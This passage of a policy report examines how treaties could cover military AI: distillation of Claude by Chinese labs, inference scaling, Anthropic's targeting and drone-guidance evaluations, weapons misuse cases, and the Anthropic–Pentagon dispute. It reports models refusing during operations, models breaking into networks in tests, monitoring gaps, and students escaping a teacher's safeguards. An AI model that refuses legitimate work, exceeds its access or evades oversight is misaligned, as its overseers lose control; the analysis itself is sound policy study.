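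Most of these judgements predate Anthropic's September figures. DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July numbered 80 times the total Lambert had dismissed, so his estimate for that company no longer holds, even if many of the new exchanges were ordinary customer requests. His point about reinforcement learning does not depend on the counts. On the public evidence, the agencies overstate the role of distillation when they call it the core of Chinese AI development, but it has become harder to call it marginal.

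The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions, because collecting and using answers on this scale takes advanced chips. The three agencies belong to a government that treats Chinese AI as a strategic rival, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to align its own agencies and legislators. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, but the logs are direct evidence of who sent requests. Any claim about what Alibaba or Moonshot then did internally must rest on less direct evidence.

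### Evidence of military use

None of this shows that an armed force used a distilled model. In February Anthropic warned that foreign labs could feed distilled abilities into military and intelligence systems, but it presented this as a risk and reported no case. The September report comes closer. Among the Moonshot customers whose requests reached Claude was one whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA. This person uploaded surveillance records of a single individual, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek likewise passed on requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. These cases suggest that people in or near armed forces use Chinese AI services. They are not evidence about distilled students, because the model that received the requests was Claude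 itself. (The same report describes people using Claude directly for weapons work, which involves no distillation either.)

Chinese journals provide more direct evidence, but it is modest. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a 2025 paper in which members of a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the summaries. This is a clear case of military researchers distilling an American model, but GPT-3.5 was already old, the task was narrow, and nothing connects the work to the commercial campaigns. Most of the public-security research that Cheung reviewed used Chinese models as teachers. He concludes that distillation of Western models plays a problematic but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

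Distillation could still contribute to military use indirectly. PLA units have asked for Qwen and DeepSeek models, and if Anthropic is right, recent versions of Qwen learned partly from Claude. No public source traces a particular ability from an American model through a Chinese one into a military system. In the closest case, Anthropic says that Zhipu, whose newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits, ran a campaign to extract cyber skills from leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3. However, Zhipu may have developed much of the skill itself, and no source identifies a military user.

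Anthropic's experiments suggest that inspectors would often fail to recognise military distillation from the subject of the questions. The company found that a student model, which does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber operations even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another.

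### Bringing a student under a treaty

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so an inspector with access to both sets of weights can compare them. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers contains none of the teacher's weights, may fall below the compute threshold, and may be held in a different state. Perfectly securing the teacher's weights would not have prevented any of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. To cover student models, a treaty body could monitor queries to the teacher, check who sends them, or adopt a rule that gives a student the same treaty status as its teacher.

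Providers already monitor queries for high volumes of repetitive requests concentrated on a few skills, which in February let Anthropic find MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. But the figures for Alibaba suggest that a lot can happen before a provider counts it, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described company monitoring for misuse in general as having "mixed success", partly because firms also want their products to be easy to use. Providers can also make answers less useful for training, although *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes such defences as being at an early stage. Monitoring cannot detect a company that buys other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, or prevent distillation from open-weight models, which a ministry can run on its own computers.

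Monitoring requests also fits poorly with purpose-blind jurisdiction. Reading requests reveals much more about their purpose than counting them per account, and it is how Anthropic learned about surveillance in Chengdu. A state is unlikely to let a foreign company or an international inspector read its ministries' questions, so a treaty body could probably ask for request volumes and patterns but not content.

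Identity checks establish who a customer is without requiring the provider to judge the customer's intent. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from countries it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. If every provider of a covered model did this, a treaty body could learn which organisations in which states were buying answers in bulk. The checks depend on genuine documents and on resellers applying them too. A properly identified customer can still use the answers to train a student model, and the provider cannot see what happens to them after delivery.

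Neither measure gives a treaty body any authority over the student once it exists. An inherited-status rule would, by covering any model trained on the outputs of a covered model, whatever its own training compute. The rule would apply to civilian and military students, including students of open-weight teachers and, if both states had joined the treaty, students developed in a different country from their teacher. Busbridge and colleagues offer a loose precedent, since they calculate a student's training compute both with and without the teacher's. Adding R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the total of each of its students would put even the smallest above the proposed limit.

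It is difficult to decide how much teacher output should bring a model under a rule. A rule based on the share of training data would miss the most efficient cases, because the 4 billion tokens from R1 equal about 0.02 per cent of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba had pre-trained the students. A rule that counted any output would cover almost every developer, since AI-written text is widespread on the web and developers everywhere train on synthetic data. For the same reason, tests cited by Cheung, in which one Qwen model identified itself as Claude and a DeepSeek model named OpenAI as its maker, prove little about deliberate distillation. A workable rule would probably have to cover the deliberate collection of more than a fixed number of tokens from a covered model. Inspectors would then have to judge whether a developer meant to distil, but not whether the purpose was military.

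If Qwen 3.5 inherited Claude's status, so would every model later fine-tuned or distilled from it, and the number of models with that status would grow quickly. Exempting small student models would limit the number, and Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. But a small model can keep a narrow skill, as R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student did when it scored 83.9 per cent on MATH.

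Enforcement would require the provider's logs, to show what the teacher produced, and the developer's training data, to show what the student learned from. In the present dispute, the logs are in American hands, the training data are in China, and each government rejects the other's account. If a defence laboratory distilled its own country's declared model on its own computers, no outside provider would see the queries and there would be no foreign record of them. Inspectors could then apply the rule only if they could examine the laboratory's training data or if the state chose to declare the student.

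## General-purpose models used for weapons and targeting without retraining

Fine-tuning and distillation produce new weights that an inspector might find, but a state that runs an existing model unchanged on a military task produces none. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people in Yemen, Russia and China had used Claude, an ordinary commercial model, for weapons work. An unmodified model's capability depends partly on how much computation is used to run it.

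### How inference compute buys performance

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so doing more work on a problem requires generating more tokens, most simply through longer reasoning. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it split up a problem and correct mistakes. On several science and mathematics tests, a model without this ability would need about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2026) in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a chart of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, in which 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. The chart has few data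 points and no numbers on its compute axis, so the slope is uncertain.

Repeated attempts help because only one has to succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts, but the user benefits only if they can tell which attempt worked. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof holds, but not whether an estimate of an adversary's intentions is right. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra inference helps most with tasks a computer can check.

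Agents combine both methods. An agent calls tools, runs what it has written, reads the result and revises its work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured the effect of feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when the software showed them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not.

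An agent's progress slows as a session gets longer. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on fourteen open-ended problems, such as making code for AI chips run faster. They compared the agents with a simple alternative, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. Their measure was the Elo scale used in chess, which turns a difference in rating, D, into a probability of winning:

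P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

D = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. The agents improved faster than this at first, then more slowly. On a shape-packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about four times in five, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. In long programming contests, the best human contestants kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off.

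### How far inference can replace training compute

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more compute for inference could reduce training compute about tenfold. In mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, Pistillo and Villalobos say that 100,000 to 1 million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. For other tasks, performance usually levels off after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also says that the tradeoff often holds only over a few factors of ten.

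In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla compared newer models on the GPQA-Diamond science test. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the score, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both ratios fall within Epoch AI's range from 2023.

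Ord had warned that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. The newer measurements are consistent with this warning. If each tenfold reduction in training compute required 14 to 25 times more inference, the smaller model would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times more. It is uncertain whether that rate would hold across such a large gap. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every release period examined, and that models with more training did better at any given inference budget. The data were sparse, and the training totals of most closed models were estimates. The comparison also covered only single runs, so it leaves out what a user could gain from repeated attempts.

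Whether a larger or smaller model gains more from extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, and the larger had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained roughly five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

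McFadyen and colleagues found similar variation when they tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, though this result is based on only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. In 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped earlier would have underestimated how much each could help an attacker willing to use more tokens.

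Large inference budgets are also becoming affordable. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI ability has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. An armed force that cannot afford enough inference for a task this year may be able to afford it next year with the same declared model.

### Tests of targeting and weapons work

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports how general-purpose models performed on military and intelligence tasks. The evaluations covered several of Anthropic's own models and open-weight Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The models received instructions and sometimes tools, but no additional training.

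| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs: median error | 181 km | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating photographs: share within 1 km | 18.0% | 23.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Locating people from their posts: median error | 21.7 km | 20.1 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone guidance: share of launches that hit | 20% | 13% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
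| Simulated payload drop, stationary target: share of flights within 5 m | Nearly all | 92% | 92% | 83% |

In the photograph test, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photos were taken from the image alone, without search tools or hidden location data. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, about a tenth of Kimi K3's 385 km. In an earlier study, top players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose because the players used street-level imagery and could move around the scene.

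The models' results were closer together when they inferred where people lived from a week of their posts. This test used 1,697 users from a public collection of tweets published in 2010. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km, while the models' medians ranged from 20 to 31 km. Only 8 per cent of the users in the collection were reliably placed within a kilometre of home by at least one model. Anthropic checked for signs that models had memorised the collection and found none.

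In a third test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, using 200 sets of artificial posts about two fictional protest movements. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on the easy and medium sets but fell behind on the hard ones. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. The posts were repetitive and unnatural, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to predict how they would perform on real accounts.

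For drone guidance, the models wrote software that steered a simulated drone towards a vehicle. Each model had five trials in each of nine settings, with twelve launches per trial, or 540 launches in all. After each launch, the model saw the result and could revise its code, the same cycle of testing and revision that agents use in civilian programming. Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20 per cent of launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6 per cent.

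These averages combine settings with very different success rates. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches and Kimi K3 on 15 per cent. Almost all of Kimi K3's hits came in this setting. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Opus 5 was the only model that tested its own code before using up a launch, and Anthropic attributes its lead partly to this.

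In the payload test, Kimi K3 came within five metres of a slow-moving target on 53 per cent of flights, compared with 76 per cent for Opus 5, but it almost never succeeded in the hardest setting. In a separate navigation test, Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres from its destination whenever the satellite signal was blocked or falsified. Opus 5 came within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal was only blocked, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

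All the weapons tests were simulations, with camera images much simpler than real ones. The evaluations also did not measure how much a model would help a person who already had engineers, parts and other software. The scores do not set a minimum for battlefield performance, because a real drone could fail in ways that the simulator did not reproduce. Anthropic nevertheless regards them as a floor, since the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and a motivated user would have both.

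Anthropic concludes that models "well short of the frontier" will have intelligence and military applications. Its results support this better for finding people than for guiding weapons. Kimi K3 came close to the best models at locating people from text and linking accounts, and it could handle a simple payload drop, but it mostly failed at guidance. An intelligence service could use even imprecise location guesses at once, because rough locations for thousands of people can narrow a search even when most are many kilometres out. Anthropic also uses the results to argue for preserving democracies' advantage in chips, a policy it already favoured.

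### Weapons projects that used Claude

The misuse report that Anthropic published alongside these tests describes six cases involving conventional weapons between December 2025 and August 2026. In four, the users were developing weapons or the software that controls them. The other two concerned procurement and intelligence.

| Actor, as the company assesses it | Aim | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
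| A group in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects | Test-fired the rocket, apparently without success; no evidence of a working weapon in service |
| A person in China associated with a defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy | A draft specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| A probably freelance team in Russia | An autonomous swarm of attack drones | Software tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards; no reported combat use |
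| A Chinese defence researcher with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science | Software to plan electronic warfare and attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with a default scenario later changed to targets in Taiwan; no reported operational use |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Goods with civilian and military uses for Russian customers | Tender documents and requests to suppliers; some final customers unconfirmed |
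| A Chinese defence intelligence writer | Information on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings intended for senior officials, including a 23-page report |

None of these users retrained Claude, but the Russian drone team trained a separate model to classify images, so its project combined an unmodified general-purpose model with a small specialised one. As with the distillation campaigns, the evidence comes from the company's own records, and its identification of some actors is a judgement. The developers in the four weapons projects already had expertise and access to hardware, so the cases show that they found Claude useful but not how far they would have got without it.

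Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each project, but a ban does not remove what a model has already produced. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, and the Chinese electronic warfare researcher was also running another model on an internal network. Such work often produces ordinary software, which can control a weapon that contains no language model. Inspecting every copy of the model's weights would not reveal that software.

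### What a treaty could measure

Inference runs on the same chips as training, but a user can spread it over smaller sites, so Ord expects it to make data-centre monitoring less effective. Military inference also looks much like ordinary use from outside. An inspector who knew which model a chip was running would still not know whether the model was answering customers' questions or sorting surveillance photographs.

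A limit on total inference would mostly catch the wrong users. Suppose an agent spends 100 million tokens on weapons software, as much as the longest sessions in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. With a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's R1 does, and two operations per parameter, the total is:

weapons project: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Now suppose the same model serves a chatbot with 100 million users, each of whom uses 1,000 tokens a day. Over a year this comes to 3.65 × 10¹³ tokens:

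chatbot: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (3.65 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chatbot uses about 365,000 times as much computation as the weapons project. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak could do the weapons work in about five hours, although inference often runs more slowly than that. The chatbot would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on annual inference, while the weapons project would fall far below it. A high inference total is not unusual for a civilian developer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that reaching a given level of performance with the least compute generally means using about as much for inference as for training.

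Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting inference per request instead. Under their rule, a regulator would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If a developer raised this to 10¹⁵, the regulator would treat the model as if its training had taken 10²⁶. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

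This would be hard to apply to current models. A model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP has roughly 90 billion parameters, so it uses more than 10¹¹ FLOP per token. It would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP after about 5,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a reasoning model working on a hard question. A user could also stay below a per-request limit by splitting the work across sessions, which sometimes improves the result, as it did in the shape-packing experiment. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that it would be difficult to monitor hundreds of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP for heavy inference.

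A treaty body could restrict how many copies of a model a state runs at once by limiting the number of chips it has. But operations per second would be an incomplete measure of those chips, because memory and communication between chips also affect inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips on these factors too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow increasing amounts of agent work. A limit tight enough to prevent a few people from writing weapons software would also leave a country with almost no civilian AI.

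Testing declared models would fit better with jurisdiction that does not depend on a model's purpose. Evaluators could give each model a large inference budget, tools and repeated attempts, then report what it can do regardless of who intends to use it. Ord recommends that regulators account for heavy inference when they assess a model's risks. Other states could use the results to estimate roughly what a military user could gain without retraining, but not to determine whether a ministry had used the model for targeting.

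## Frontier models on American classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the American armed forces and intelligence agencies have run commercial frontier models on classified networks, which hold secret data and have no connection to the public internet. The companies and the Pentagon announced most of these deployments themselves. In 2026, a lawsuit over Anthropic's deployment produced unusually detailed evidence of what a supplier hands over and what it can see afterwards.

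### The first deployments and the contracts of 2025

In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies. That November, Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on systems approved for data up to the secret level. The Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

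The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users, in March 2025, about three months before the company announced them in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The March date comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August 2026 in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. The two sides mostly do not dispute the facts it sets out. Anthropic said it had built the models using feedback from government customers and had given them the same safety testing as its other models. It expected agencies to use them for work such as intelligence analysis, threat assessment and strategic planning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

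On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The tools now running on classified networks are based on these prototypes.

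Built In, a trade publication, reported that Claude was the only model permitted for classified work at the Pentagon until early 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called the Pentagon's reliance on Claude alone a mistake. Neither account mentions Microsoft's GPT-4 service, perhaps because Microsoft had built it for intelligence agencies.

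### GenAI.mil and unclassified work

News reports often mention these deployments alongside GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026.

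People use GenAI.mil largely for office work. The Pentagon says its version of ChatGPT will help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In September 2026 one official told Vincent that the platform did not let them build agents or connect a model to their inbox. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the same official could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems. The number of people who use GenAI.mil is therefore weak evidence of how armed forces use models in operations.

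The Pentagon had planned to add Claude as well. Negotiations over this began in autumn 2025 and started the dispute that ended Anthropic's position on the classified networks.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the military's use of Claude and to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep sabotaged equipment out of national security systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use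 the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the courts determine what is lawful, and officials who answer to the public choose among the lawful options. A supplier that adds its own limits, it argued, takes part of that choice for itself. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael objected that a commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic's answer. According to his court declaration, the company's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception to either limit.

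Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to Michael that Anthropic had set the limits because it knew how the models fail, not to second-guess military operations. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic noted that the Pentagon and other agencies already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, which its two limits did not restrict. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

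These arguments only partly address each other. The Pentagon can test a model's reliability itself and decide how much error to accept, though it knows less than the developer about how the model was trained. Testing does not resolve the worry about surveillance. Anthropic objected that a reliable model could do lawful things that the law should perhaps forbid, which is why "all lawful uses" did not reassure it. Whether the law should forbid those uses is a question for legislators, and this supports the Pentagon's view of who should decide.

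Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced the designation. That night OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected OpenAI's bans on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had also made a deal for classified use of Grok.

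OpenAI's stated limits sound similar to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected. They may be weaker, since "human responsibility" could mean that an officer answers for a weapon's actions without approving each strike. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's contract "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its contract.

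### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the first designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law behind that designation covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not qualify. She also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

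The federal appeals court in Washington instead sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, saying that judges should not manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

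Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude under the second law, while Lin's decision against the government-wide ban remained in force after the appeals ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's summary of the petition in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no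 decision had become public by early December.

### Moving classified work to other suppliers

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy technology from eight companies on classified systems: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the Pentagon that it had disclosed virtually nothing about the terms (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

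The 180 days ended at the start of September. On the 10th, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. Vincent quotes this as a spoken estimate, and Michael did not explain whether it counted systems, users or tasks. He forecast that the rest would move by the end of the month, but it may not have. The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data, had moved months earlier. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had helped bring about the change and had reason to praise it.

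While other parts of the government were moving away from Anthropic, news reports in April, cited in Lin's order, said the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Michael did not say what would happen to the copies of Claude that classified systems no longer needed. Anthropic has no access to those copies, so it could not check whether anyone had deleted them.

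### What Anthropic hands over

Claude Gov differs from the commercial model in its safeguards and in the uses that Anthropic's terms allow. The order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these differences:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, in real time | Records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts |
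| Power to intervene | In some cases | None |
| Permitted uses | A stricter usage policy | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Uses ruled out for the Pentagon | Not applicable | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions in the last row, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The two sides therefore spent months negotiating a promise that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic finding out. This weakens both the charge that the company held a veto over operations and the company's claim that its limits offered protection.

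Once Anthropic provides a model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor, its role in the deployment ends and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. A model that runs on an isolated network needs its weights on that network, so at least one copy is outside the developer's control. The court's statement of facts does not identify who administers the files, how many copies exist or whether encryption stops the customer from copying them. Before each new model is deployed, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it on prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic does not supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

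Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector at Anthropic, which needed to show that it could not sabotage its own product. The government had good reason to contradict the declaration but did not, so the evidence that Anthropic could not shut off Claude during an operation is much stronger than an ordinary company statement. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might do so. A week later he warned only about future versions, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic repeated in an April filing to the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

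The appeals court's worry about models that shut down applies even without a remote switch. Training can make a model refuse a request, and the model can still refuse after its weights are moved to a network that the developer cannot reach.

### Who may tune a model after delivery

Anthropic tailors Claude Gov before delivering it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the commercial model instead of a Claude Gov model. The tailoring therefore probably includes making the model refuse less, but the order's account of the facts does not describe how Anthropic trains it to do so.

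It is less clear whether anyone may change the model later. Ramasamy's declaration describes deployed models as static, meaning that they do not change on their own and that Anthropic trains a replacement instead of updating the old model. That description does not rule out fine-tuning by the Pentagon or a contractor, for instance with a separate adapter.

The Pentagon's complaint about Claude's built-in restrictions suggests that the department lacked either the right or the means to retrain the model, though this is an inference and not a known term of the contract. The appeals court majority accepted that the restrictions could make Claude unreliable for military operations. A customer free to retrain the model could have tried to remove them, as Scale AI did with Llama to make Defense Llama. The Pentagon's position may differ for some of the new suppliers. Nvidia, for example, publishes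 the weights of its own language models, so anyone can tune them.

The available documents on OpenAI's work leave the same question open. The Intercept (2026) published a heavily redacted document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Intercept had asked the government only for final, signed contracts, so either the government released the wrong document or OpenAI's account is mistaken. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that behaved differently from the public one, though it does not show what the Pentagon received.

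Public descriptions of military versions are also vague about what has changed. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", and the Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as "tailored to warfighter needs". The features the Pentagon lists are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved sets of instructions and documents), all of which a supplier can provide without changing the model's weights. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions whether a military version is a derivative or an ordinary model with a different interface.

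### What the developer can learn about use

Claude Gov's risk scores are a limited record of its use, but the record stays with the customer. The court's facts do not show how long the Pentagon keeps it or whether anyone reviews it. There is less evidence about the other suppliers. Altman said that OpenAI would build safeguards into its deployment to make sure its models behaved properly. These might give the company more information than Anthropic had, or might only mean extra training before delivery. Biddle's documents include one contract for OpenAI's work on a classified network, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

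Contract documents also show close cooperation before deployment. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting systems. Contract wording on the AI Now Institute's website states that developers can help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubted that the developers were fit for this, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. Close cooperation is compatible with Anthropic's account, because engineers can help design a targeting tool without ever seeing the targets that officers enter into it. They would know its purpose, but not how often anyone used it or with what result.

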